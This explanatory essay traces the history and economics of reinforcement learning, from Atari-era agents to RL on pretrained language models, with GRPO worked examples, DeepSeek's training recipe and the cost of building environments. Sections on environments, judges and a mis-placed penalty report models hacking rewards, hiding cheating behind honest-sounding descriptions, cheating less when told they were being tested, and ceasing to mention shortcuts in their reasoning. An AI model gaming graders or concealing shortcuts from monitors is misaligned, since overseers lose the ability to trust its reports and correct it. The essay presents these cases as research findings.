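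Training on existing text also uses chips more efficiently. A model can train on every position in a passage at once because all the tokens are already known. In RL, a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time moving the model's weights in and out of memory. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in RL.

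A fixed dataset also helps researchers build on each other's work. In *The Trouble With Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Ng notes that people all over the world can tune their algorithms on the same data, whereas even physical robots of the same design differ slightly. From his own experience, he guesses that bad settings make supervised learning 3 to 10 times slower, but can make RL 100 times slower or keep it from learning at all.

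### Small runs that predict large ones

In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a model's loss fell smoothly as they increased its size, its data and its computation. With the other two large enough not to get in the way, the relation with computation was roughly

loss ∝ computation^(−0.05)

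so each tenfold increase cut the loss by about 11%. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The depth and width of the network made little difference within a wide range, which spared developers much of the search that RL teams had to do.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised the advice in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

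loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the randomness of text that no model could predict. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.99. The formula gives 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about the same computation. The team trained that model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

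The scaling advice that Kaplan's team published in 2020 favoured models that were too large for their data. This was partly because the team had used the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of different lengths, which made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to. Pretraining therefore had tuning errors too, but this one only made models less efficient and didn't leave any of them worse than random.

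In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. A company that can do this knows roughly what loss it will get before it pays for the full training run. It knows less about what the model will be able to do, although Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

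RL had no comparable tool. When a small run failed, the method might be bad or the random seed might just be unlucky, as in three of Irpan's ten pendulum runs. Success rates also hide early progress. If an agent's chance of success rises a hundredfold, from one in ten million to one in 100,000, 1,000 test attempts will almost certainly show no successes either before or after. Pretraining loss does show early progress, because making a correct token ten times more likely lowers the loss at that position by 2.3, however unlikely the token still is. In 2025, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues wrote in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that RL for language models still lacked the predictive methods that pretraining had long used.

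### How much a pass or fail can teach

Pretraining also gives a model far more information to learn from. Suppose that an attempt can only pass or fail, and that the agent passes with probability p. The result then carries, on average, at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The table gives this limit for several success rates, and the number of tokens that a language model has to write per bit if each attempt takes 10,000 tokens.

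| Success rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Tokens written per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 877,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 6.8 million |

Rare success would be a problem even if attempts were short. Suppose the right answer is a single token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.1%. In pretraining, the model is shown that token, which provides about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000). In RL, the model guesses and learns only whether it was right, which provides 0.011 bits on average, almost 900 times less.

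Ord estimated that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 16 bits, but a model soon learns to predict most of that. Reasoning models were writing over 10,000 tokens per attempt, so reinforcement learning provided less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guessed that each attempt would take a million tokens.

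John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, made a similar argument in September 2025 in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*. One of its examples is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with RL directly after pretraining. The RL run took 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. Those 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, or two-thirds of a megabyte. DeepSeek reported pretraining the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 44 trillion bits at Ord's 3 bits per token. Pretraining took about 27 times as much computing time as the RL and offered about eight million times as much information.

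If a model learns so little from RL, a small number of adjustable weights should be enough to store what it learns. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. On about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each, RL could supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA, with 3 million weights, did as well as training all 8 billion of the model's weights. When the lab instead trained models to imitate example answers, the small versions fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

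These figures are upper limits on what a model can learn from the reward. An agent can learn from more than its reward. DreamerV3 learned from every image it saw, and AlphaGo Zero got a training target for each move from its search. Developers can also give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

### Fewer bits, better aimed

Counting bits treats all information as equally useful, but much of what pretraining offers is less useful. Ord's example is the exact wording of a hastily written comment on a discussion board. The 2022 scaling law gives an idea of how much of the information is like this. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 equals 2.8 bits per token, and 2.4 of those bits come from the constant term, which no model could learn to predict.

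Beren Millidge, an AI researcher at Zyphra, developed this reply in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He at first accepted the version of the argument he attributes to Ord and Patel, but it didn't fit his observation that RL can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, which would be nearly impossible in pretraining. He thinks this is because a pass or fail concerns exactly what the developer wants, while most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task. He also points out that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than RL, even though imitation provides a target at every token.

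*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* tested how small a change to a model can improve its reasoning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems, adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with RL, but only to 83% with supervised training on worked answers. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95% with RL and 84% with supervised training. Morris and colleagues explain that RL compares many attempts, so whatever leads to success adds up across them and everything else tends to cancel out. Supervised training doesn't separate the parts of a worked answer that matter from the rest, so the model also uses its few adjustable numbers to reproduce the wording.

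The comparison was imperfect, because the supervised model imitated answers it hadn't written, which may have put it at a disadvantage, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. But 26 bytes is too little to store a knowledge of arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve most of these problems, and RL made it do so more reliably.

Millidge accepts this limit, saying that RL works when the desired behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does, but could not teach a model language from nothing. He thinks this is also why larger networks did little for older RL agents, which received too little information to make use of the extra capacity. DreamerV3 did improve as its developers enlarged it, which fits his account because it could learn from every observation.

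### From Universe to language models

OpenAI tried to make RL less narrow by supplying more environments. In December 2016 it released Universe, a platform with about a thousand of them, including browser games and tasks on web pages. Agents saw the screen and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle one agent could learn to use any program. OpenAI hoped that an agent trained in many environments would quickly master new ones.

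The project didn't work, and Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on it, told Patel in an October 2025 interview that it came far too early. An agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never earns a reward, and the networks of the time had no useful knowledge to start from. OpenAI turned to single games, especially Dota 2, where it could run huge numbers of matches and write a detailed reward function.

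OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, during its Dota project, and developers still had to train that model further for each task. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks from a prompt alone. That ability, together with the scaling laws, gave companies a reason to put most of their computing power into pretraining for the next few years.

RL returned as a small final stage of training. In 2022, OpenAI built InstructGPT by using PPO to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, with rewards based on which answers people preferred. OpenAI reported that this stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, 1.6% of what GPT-3's pretraining had taken.

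### RL's share of training compute

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the computing time used for pretraining. Chips run less efficiently in RL, so the number of calculations was probably a smaller fraction of pretraining's, perhaps around 2% on Epoch AI's assumptions.

RL compute then grew quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that it rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. xAI described Grok 4's RL as on the scale of pretraining. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* points out that such increases were possible only because RL started from a very low base. OpenAI hasn't published o1's share, but if it was also 3.75%, one tenfold increase would bring it to 37.5%, and a second would take it far past pretraining.

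Companies gained a lot from pretraining. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. In an article, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several models' pretraining losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The figures below come from a Japanese news report on that article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

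| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved mainly through much more pretraining, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Changes after pretraining, mostly RL, raised o3's score by 22 points with almost no change in the loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the evaluations used different configurations, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

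Figures for 2026 are incomplete. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, says that the software company Cursor disclosed spending more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. If so, RL took over half of the combined compute. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), but Anthropic didn't say how much was RL. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) gives indirect evidence. It compares the resources needed for leading work on post-training, the stages after pretraining, with those needed for pretraining in early 2023, when pretraining was becoming too expensive for most researchers.

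RL's share won't necessarily keep rising, because pretraining has sped up again. Cotra and Denain analysed 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. But the measurement uses a small set of OpenAI's own code, and Ord suspects that the sudden change may be an artefact, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

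### Hand tuning and its rivals

Hand tuning is one explanation for why RL scaled late. Others are that RL needed too many attempts, that agents started without any knowledge of the world, and that there weren't enough environments.

Companies scaled up RL without waiting for more reliable algorithms, so unreliable algorithms were not the main obstacle. OpenAI used PPO, an algorithm from 2017, for both OpenAI Five and InstructGPT, and the methods that followed for language models are mostly simpler than PPO. Companies did not scale up DreamerV3, though it came much closer to working without tuning. RL also remained hard to run. Millidge describes RL on language models as extremely sensitive to slightly outdated data and to tiny numerical differences between the programs that write answers and those that train on them. Companies put up with this once each run improved a model that many people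 could use. Fragile training evidently makes RL much more expensive, but it doesn't prevent scaling when the result is valuable enough.

The number of attempts didn't fall much either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed 5.3 million, slightly more than the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that training has become much more data-efficient in recent years, and thinks that developers have mainly widened and improved the data. Yet RL can improve a pretrained model at a particular task within a few updates. The most likely explanation is that older agents needed so many attempts largely because they lacked prior knowledge and had to learn everything from the reward, including how to see and move.

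In his 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that RL researchers had concentrated on algorithms, treated the environment as secondary, and mostly ignored what the agent knows before RL training. In his view, this prior knowledge turned out to matter most and algorithms least. OpenAI had good algorithms and had built many environments, but its agents couldn't use computers or the web until language models supplied the missing knowledge. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data.

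AlphaStar provides the clearest evidence that human examples help, because its developers kept the game and the algorithm the same, and adding human games raised its rating from 149 to 1,540. AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games, since even random games of Go produce winners. Prior knowledge matters most when an untrained agent almost never succeeds, as in nearly all useful work with language. An agent that picks each token at random from 100,000 options has a one in 10²⁵ chance of producing a particular five-token answer.

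When a pretrained model lacks the knowledge to succeed at a task often enough for RL to work, developers now first train it on more text that resembles the task, a stage called mid-training. Millidge explains that this raises the success rate enough for RL to work.

Universe had a thousand environments and they weren't enough, which suggests that a lack of environments wasn't the main cause. It was a weak test, though, because the environments ran in real time and so supplied experience slowly. Environments have become more of a constraint now that models know enough to learn from them. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies. The interviewees worried about models that cheat the grader and about keeping quality up as they build more environments.

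A better test would start with the same tasks and algorithm and separately vary the agent's prior knowledge, the amount of tuning and the number of environments. Published experiments have mostly varied one of these at a time, on different tasks, so the effects of the three are hard to compare.

A lack of knowledge also can't fully explain the companies' decisions. In 2020 nobody could be sure that pretraining would later make RL work so much better. But companies could see that a larger language model would predictably have a lower loss and be useful for many things, while a larger RL project would need its own simulator, reward and hyperparameter sweep, and would probably yield one more specialized system. Hand work was a major factor in that choice. Much of it was specifying tasks, which a better algorithm would not have eliminated. People who build environments for language models still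 do this work.

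## Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models: what tuning went away and what replaced it

A pretrained language model starts RL with much of the knowledge that older agents had to learn from the reward. DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, before any RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the model could write plausible solutions from the beginning. If it had the same 15.6% chance on every problem, 16 attempts at one problem would include at least one success 93% of the time. Because some attempts already succeed, the designer can use a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, whereas OpenAI Five's developers had to write about 20 reward terms by hand.

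Text also gives very different tasks the same form. MR.Q needed a different first network for images than for joint angles, and TD-MPC2 padded every robot's data to the same length. A language model receives a maths question, a bug report or a description of a web page as tokens, and it acts by writing tokens, some of which may be commands to other programs. Adding a task may require connecting those programs, but it doesn't require designing a new network.

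One model can therefore train on many tasks at once. DeepSeek's reasoning problems for RL included 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science and 15,000 logic puzzles, as well as programming tasks. A right answer earned the same reward in every subject, which avoided the differences in reward scale that make it hard to train one agent on several Atari games.

### One GRPO update, with numbers

DeepSeek used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that its researchers had introduced in 2024 to make PPO simpler and cheaper. PPO trains a value network, which for language models is usually about as large as the policy. This network has to predict from a half-written solution whether the final answer will be right, although the model may later notice a mistake and start again. GRPO has no value network. It has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the answers:

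advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. In PPO's clipped objective, the algorithm applies each answer's advantage to every token in that answer. This makes tokens in the two correct answers more likely and tokens in the other six less likely. A mistaken step in a correct answer therefore gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

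If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight are correct, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. Every advantage is also zero if all eight are wrong. In both cases, the model learns nothing about the task from the eight answers, even though generating them takes the usual amount of compute.

The table shows how often this happens if each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability.

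| Success rate | Groups of 16 that teach nothing | Groups of 64 that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | almost none | almost none |
| 95% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 85% | 53% |

A pretrained model makes RL practical because it puts many useful tasks in the middle rows, where the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. But developers have to find tasks in that range, and a task moves out of the range as the model improves.

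Dividing by the standard deviation removes the need to tune the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the advantages unchanged. But it can also magnify noise. If eight attempts at the pendulum earn between 0.500 and 0.501, GRPO gives these trivial differences as much weight as the difference between success and failure. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division for this reason.

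GRPO also doesn't need a separate value learning rate or the return-mixing parameter λ. Guo and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on a set of maths problems. With λ at 0.95, a value that suited robots and is the default in most public PPO programs, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ at 1, it nearly caught up. λ matters so much because the answers are long. At the start of a 1,000-token solution, a λ of 0.95 gives the actual result a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻²², so the policy learns almost entirely from the value network's estimates.

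### DeepSeek's recipe

RL on problems with checkable answers began to attract attention with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, but OpenAI did not publish its method. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a method that other developers could copy.

For its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company applied GRPO directly to the pretrained model, without first training it on worked examples. The reward was verifiable, meaning that a program could compute it by a fixed check. The program compared final answers in mathematics with a reference and ran code against tests. The model received a second reward, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. The developers left out mathematical proofs because they had no reliable way to check them. They also didn't use another neural network to score the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such networks in long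 training runs.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. When the model answered each question 16 times and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer, and the model more often went back to check its work or tried another approach, although the reward was not based on either behavior.

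The developers still had to choose settings. They set a small penalty for straying from a reference copy of the model, similar to the one that kept AlphaStar close to human play, and replaced the copy every 400 steps. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and answer length both jumped. For the next model, they set the clipping threshold ε to 10, compared with PPO's usual 0.2. This lets a token become up to 11 times as likely before the clip takes effect, and puts no limit on how much less likely it can become. They reported that a lower threshold hurt performance and a higher one could make training unstable. These choices mattered, but one set of them served tens of thousands of problems in several subjects, whereas Adkins and colleagues had found a different best setting for each of five simulated robots.

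DeepSeek-R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. To turn it into a product, DeepSeek brought back a good deal of hand work:

- People rewrote some of its solutions in a more natural style. A language model imitated them to produce thousands of examples, which people then checked, and the base model trained on these first.
- A round of RL added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the model slightly less accurate.
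- The developers collected about 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were correct solutions to reasoning problems, and trained on those.
- A last round of RL combined the automatic checks with learned scores for helpfulness and safety.

The result, DeepSeek-R1, scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but it was much better at following instructions and giving answers that people would like.

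### When the value network is worth having

After DeepSeek's success, most open-source developers gave up value networks. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a good choice in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. The team, mostly at the data company Scale AI, did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO started from the same policy, used the same objective and made the same number of attempts per update.

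The pendulum and HalfCheetah tasks were cut to 5, 25 or 200 steps, with a single reward at the end. The other tasks were short maths problems and command-line tasks in which a model could take up to 64 turns. The team also varied how much PPO relied on its value network. The table gives the batch size, in attempts per update, at which GRPO took a lasting lead or PPO lost its lead. A tie means that neither was ahead at the largest batch size.

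| Task | Against PPO with heavy reliance | Against PPO with light reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO leads from 4,096 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
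| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Tie from 256 | PPO still leads at 65,536 |
| Maths | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Command line | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 |

A value network makes each update less noisy, and so does a larger batch. But the network's errors also push updates in a slightly wrong direction, and no batch size corrects that. Wei and colleagues describe how well an update from B attempts points in the ideal direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as roughly

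c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is how well the average update points that way and ν measures the noise. Take invented values of c = 0.8 and ν = 100 for PPO, and c = 1 and ν = 1,000 for GRPO. With 64 attempts, PPO scores 0.50 and GRPO 0.25. They are level at 1,500 attempts, and with 16,384 PPO is stuck at 0.80 while GRPO reaches 0.97.

Wei and colleagues found that the noise on the two control tasks grew with the length of the task. On HalfCheetah, GRPO's ν rose from 144 for attempts of 5 steps to 4,032 for attempts of 200. In a longer attempt, the same reward covers more actions, so the algorithm needs more attempts to find out which ones mattered. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) similarly concluded from older RL tasks that a learned value function remains essential when attempts are long.

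Computing requirements also affect the choice. On command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update did as well as GRPO with 512, and took 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO using 18–29% less computation, because the value network then used more computation than it saved. Each command-line setting had only one training run, so luck could account for some of the differences. The team also gave PPO's value networks advantages that took work to prepare, training them in advance and showing them information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution or the grading tests.

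GRPO has fewer settings to tune because it drops the value network, but it may need many more attempts per update. This drawback grows as tasks get longer, since each long attempt at an office or software task takes a lot of compute. Whether to drop the value network therefore still depends on the task.

### Building environments

An environment for a language model consists of the actions the model can take and the files, programs or websites that respond to them. A task adds a prompt and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the result. Barber and Denain give examples from their interviews. For a software task, the builder takes a version of a real project that fails some of its tests, supplies an operating system and tools, and has the grader run the tests again. For an office task, the builder might write a working copy of Excel, ask the model for a table of revenue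 by region, and have the grader compare the result with a reference. One copy of Excel can be used for hundreds of tasks, but a software environment is often used for only one.

Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check. By about the start of 2026, demand was growing fastest for business tasks, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. SemiAnalysis describes how builders combine copies of several products into one environment. A model might be writing code when a simulated Slack message from a colleague changes the request.

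Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, with rare cases at $20,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack could cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four or five times as much. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks.

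Computing power still costs far more in total. OpenAI's research computing alone was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that companies should therefore pay for good tasks. It assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, so training on a task costs $480 each time, or $2,400 over five uses. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Mechanize attributes the figure of 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but Guo and colleagues report 16 answers per question. With 16 attempts, the computation for five uses would cost $600, less than the price of a $2,000 task.

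Specialised start-ups build many of these environments, as do older firms such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data and can recruit experts quickly. AI companies also build their own, partly to keep their training plans secret, and some work with the makers of the software they want their models to use.

The work differs from tuning a learning rate, but it is still laborious. Task writers need to know the field, have a feel for what current models can do, and get the difficulty right. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, for the reason the GRPO table shows. A task that a model never solves may be impossible, so one founder wanted another person to solve it without seeing the answer. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may replace the task with a harder one. This is a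 curriculum, as in older RL, except that people have to write thousands of tasks for it.

### How far models build the tasks

Language models already do part of this work. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites that did not publish their tests. It had an earlier model write programs to generate test inputs. It then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that known incorrect solutions failed. Programs also generated some of its logic puzzles, and they can produce any number of puzzles with known answers.

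This worked because the sites had large collections of right and wrong solutions to check the tests against. A new spreadsheet task has no such collection. One researcher told Barber and Denain that people often had AI write copies of websites that were too buggy to use for training. Others worried that contractors were secretly using language models to write their tasks, and a founder said that experts were easier to find than to manage. Models have since become better programmers, so copies of software should be cheaper to build, but a faithful copy of Slack can still come with a grader that is easy to fool.

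Interviewees considered it most important to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution online, or find the real fix in the project's later history if the environment's builder forgot to remove it. One founder said that closing such loopholes took many rounds of checking. The boat that circled in a lagoon exploited a score designed for human players, but models also exploit scores that environment builders write specifically for training.

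### Rubrics and judges

Many useful tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers often give a second language model a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and have it judge the work. For a market report, the rubric might award a point for naming the three main competitors, another for recent sales figures and another for a clear recommendation. One judge can apply rubrics to almost any subject, so nobody has to write a grading program for each task. But the policy learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, so it might invent the sales figures if the judge can't look them up.

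When DeepSeek trained a network to score helpfulness, it had a language model compare pairs of answers, four times each with the order shuffled, since judges can favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference and made sure that the preferred answers were not longer overall than the rejected ones. Even with these precautions, it used learned preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had trained against automatic checks for 10,400 steps. The two runs differed in other ways, but evidently DeepSeek could train for much longer against a fixed check than against a learned one.

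More capable models can also be more persuasive. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) spent a couple of days testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempted it to cheat, and calls the test very tentative. Fable cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. After skimming the attempts the grader had marked as cheating, peralice suspected that the grader was wrong, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, enough to hide what the code was doing. A judge that trusted the model's account could have made the same mistake and rewarded the cheating.

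On one of these tasks, Fable took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor took the shortcut about as often either way (57% and 53%). People who test a grader before training may therefore see less cheating than the training run will produce.

### A penalty in the wrong place

The effect of a reward depends heavily on which part of a model's output it covers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by doing the task properly or by no longer writing about the shortcut. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the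 end.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same, so the penalty is the most likely cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

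In older RL, a bad reward usually produced behaviour people could see, such as a boat on fire or a robot on its back. Here the penalty made the behaviour harder to see, and anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Old labour in a new place?

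On one view, the case-by-case work has only moved, from writing a reward for each robot task to writing a grader for each office task. Even when a language model writes the rewards for simulated robots, people still supply the simulator and a measure of success. If a model needs a separate environment for every program and profession, the work will never end.

The opposing view is that skills learned on some tasks carry over to others. Barber and Denain cite Karpathy's observation that models trained on many checkable tasks develop strategies that look like reasoning. Suppose a replica of a spreadsheet program for training costs $300,000, and 300 tasks to go with it cost $1,000 each, for a total of $600,000. If training improves the model on only those 300 tasks, the cost is $2,000 per task. If it also improves the model on 30,000 other jobs that people do with spreadsheets, the cost is about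 $20 per job, and the same model can apply the skill for every user.

DeepSeek's results offer some evidence on how far skills transfer. The company tested its model before and after a round of RL focused on reasoning, and before and after the last round, which added general requests and preference scores.

| Test | Reasoning round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
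| MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) | 74.1 → 83.8 | 83.1 → 84.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (programming) | 6.7 → 25.6 | 44.8 → 53.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 39.6 → 44.6 | 45.6 → 49.2 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 71.7 → 72.0 | 78.1 → 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preferred answers) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

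Training on reasoning problems helped with a wide range of questions and with programming, but it did little for following instructions or for writing answers that judges preferred. Scores in those two areas rose sharply only when DeepSeek added a reward for them. Skills therefore seem to have transferred between tasks that call for similar reasoning, and much less to tasks where answers are judged by different standards.

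This is a rough test of transfer because the training problems already covered several subjects, so the gains in science and programming may have come from practice in those subjects. Some of the improvement in mathematics also restored what the model had lost when it trained on the more readable examples. After that training, it scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A cleaner experiment would leave one subject out of training and measure how much training on the others improved the model's performance in it.

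Companies' purchases also suggest that transfer is real but limited. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks were easy to make but carried over less well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Companies also pay for copies of Salesforce to train models in, which they would have little reason to do if practice in mathematics were enough to teach a model to use it. But computing costs so much more than environments that even a small improvement on a valuable task can justify the price, so these purchases do not prove that a model would fail without them.

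RL on language models still compares well with older RL. Training DeepMind's agent on one Atari game usually made the next game harder to learn, whereas DeepSeek trained one model on several subjects together and improved it in most of them. A finished environment can also produce good examples for training other models. But tasks for language models, such as those involving a spreadsheet, have a fixed difficulty, so once a new model solves one nearly every time, people or other models have to write a harder one. Go did not have this problem because in self-play the opponent improves along with the agent, so one set of rules can provide a suitable challenge indefinitely.

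## Whether reinforcement learning can be scaled predictably

A company that has paid for thousands of tasks still has to decide how much computing power to devote to training on them and which settings to use. In pretraining, developers can answer such questions with small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted GPT-4's final loss. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, lists three things that developers need to know before a large run: how well the model will perform, how to divide the computation between a larger model and more data, and which hyperparameters to use.

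A formula that gave all three for any task would let researchers calculate most of what they now tune by hand. Since 2021, researchers have found formulas that work well for particular games, simulated robots and sets of maths problems, but they have had to fit new constants for almost every new task.

### Why raw reward is a poor yardstick

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as computation grows, which makes it easy to extrapolate. Reward depends on what the designer chose to score, and it may rise unevenly. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game where the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more skill to average 15 or 20. A curve fitted to the slow early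 stage would therefore fail to predict the faster rise that follows.

They replaced the score with what they call intrinsic performance, the least computation needed to reach that score with a model of any size in the same family. Suppose an average of 10 points takes at least 100 units of computation, and an average of 20 takes at least 130. An agent that improves from 10 to 20 has doubled its score, but its intrinsic performance has risen by only 30%.

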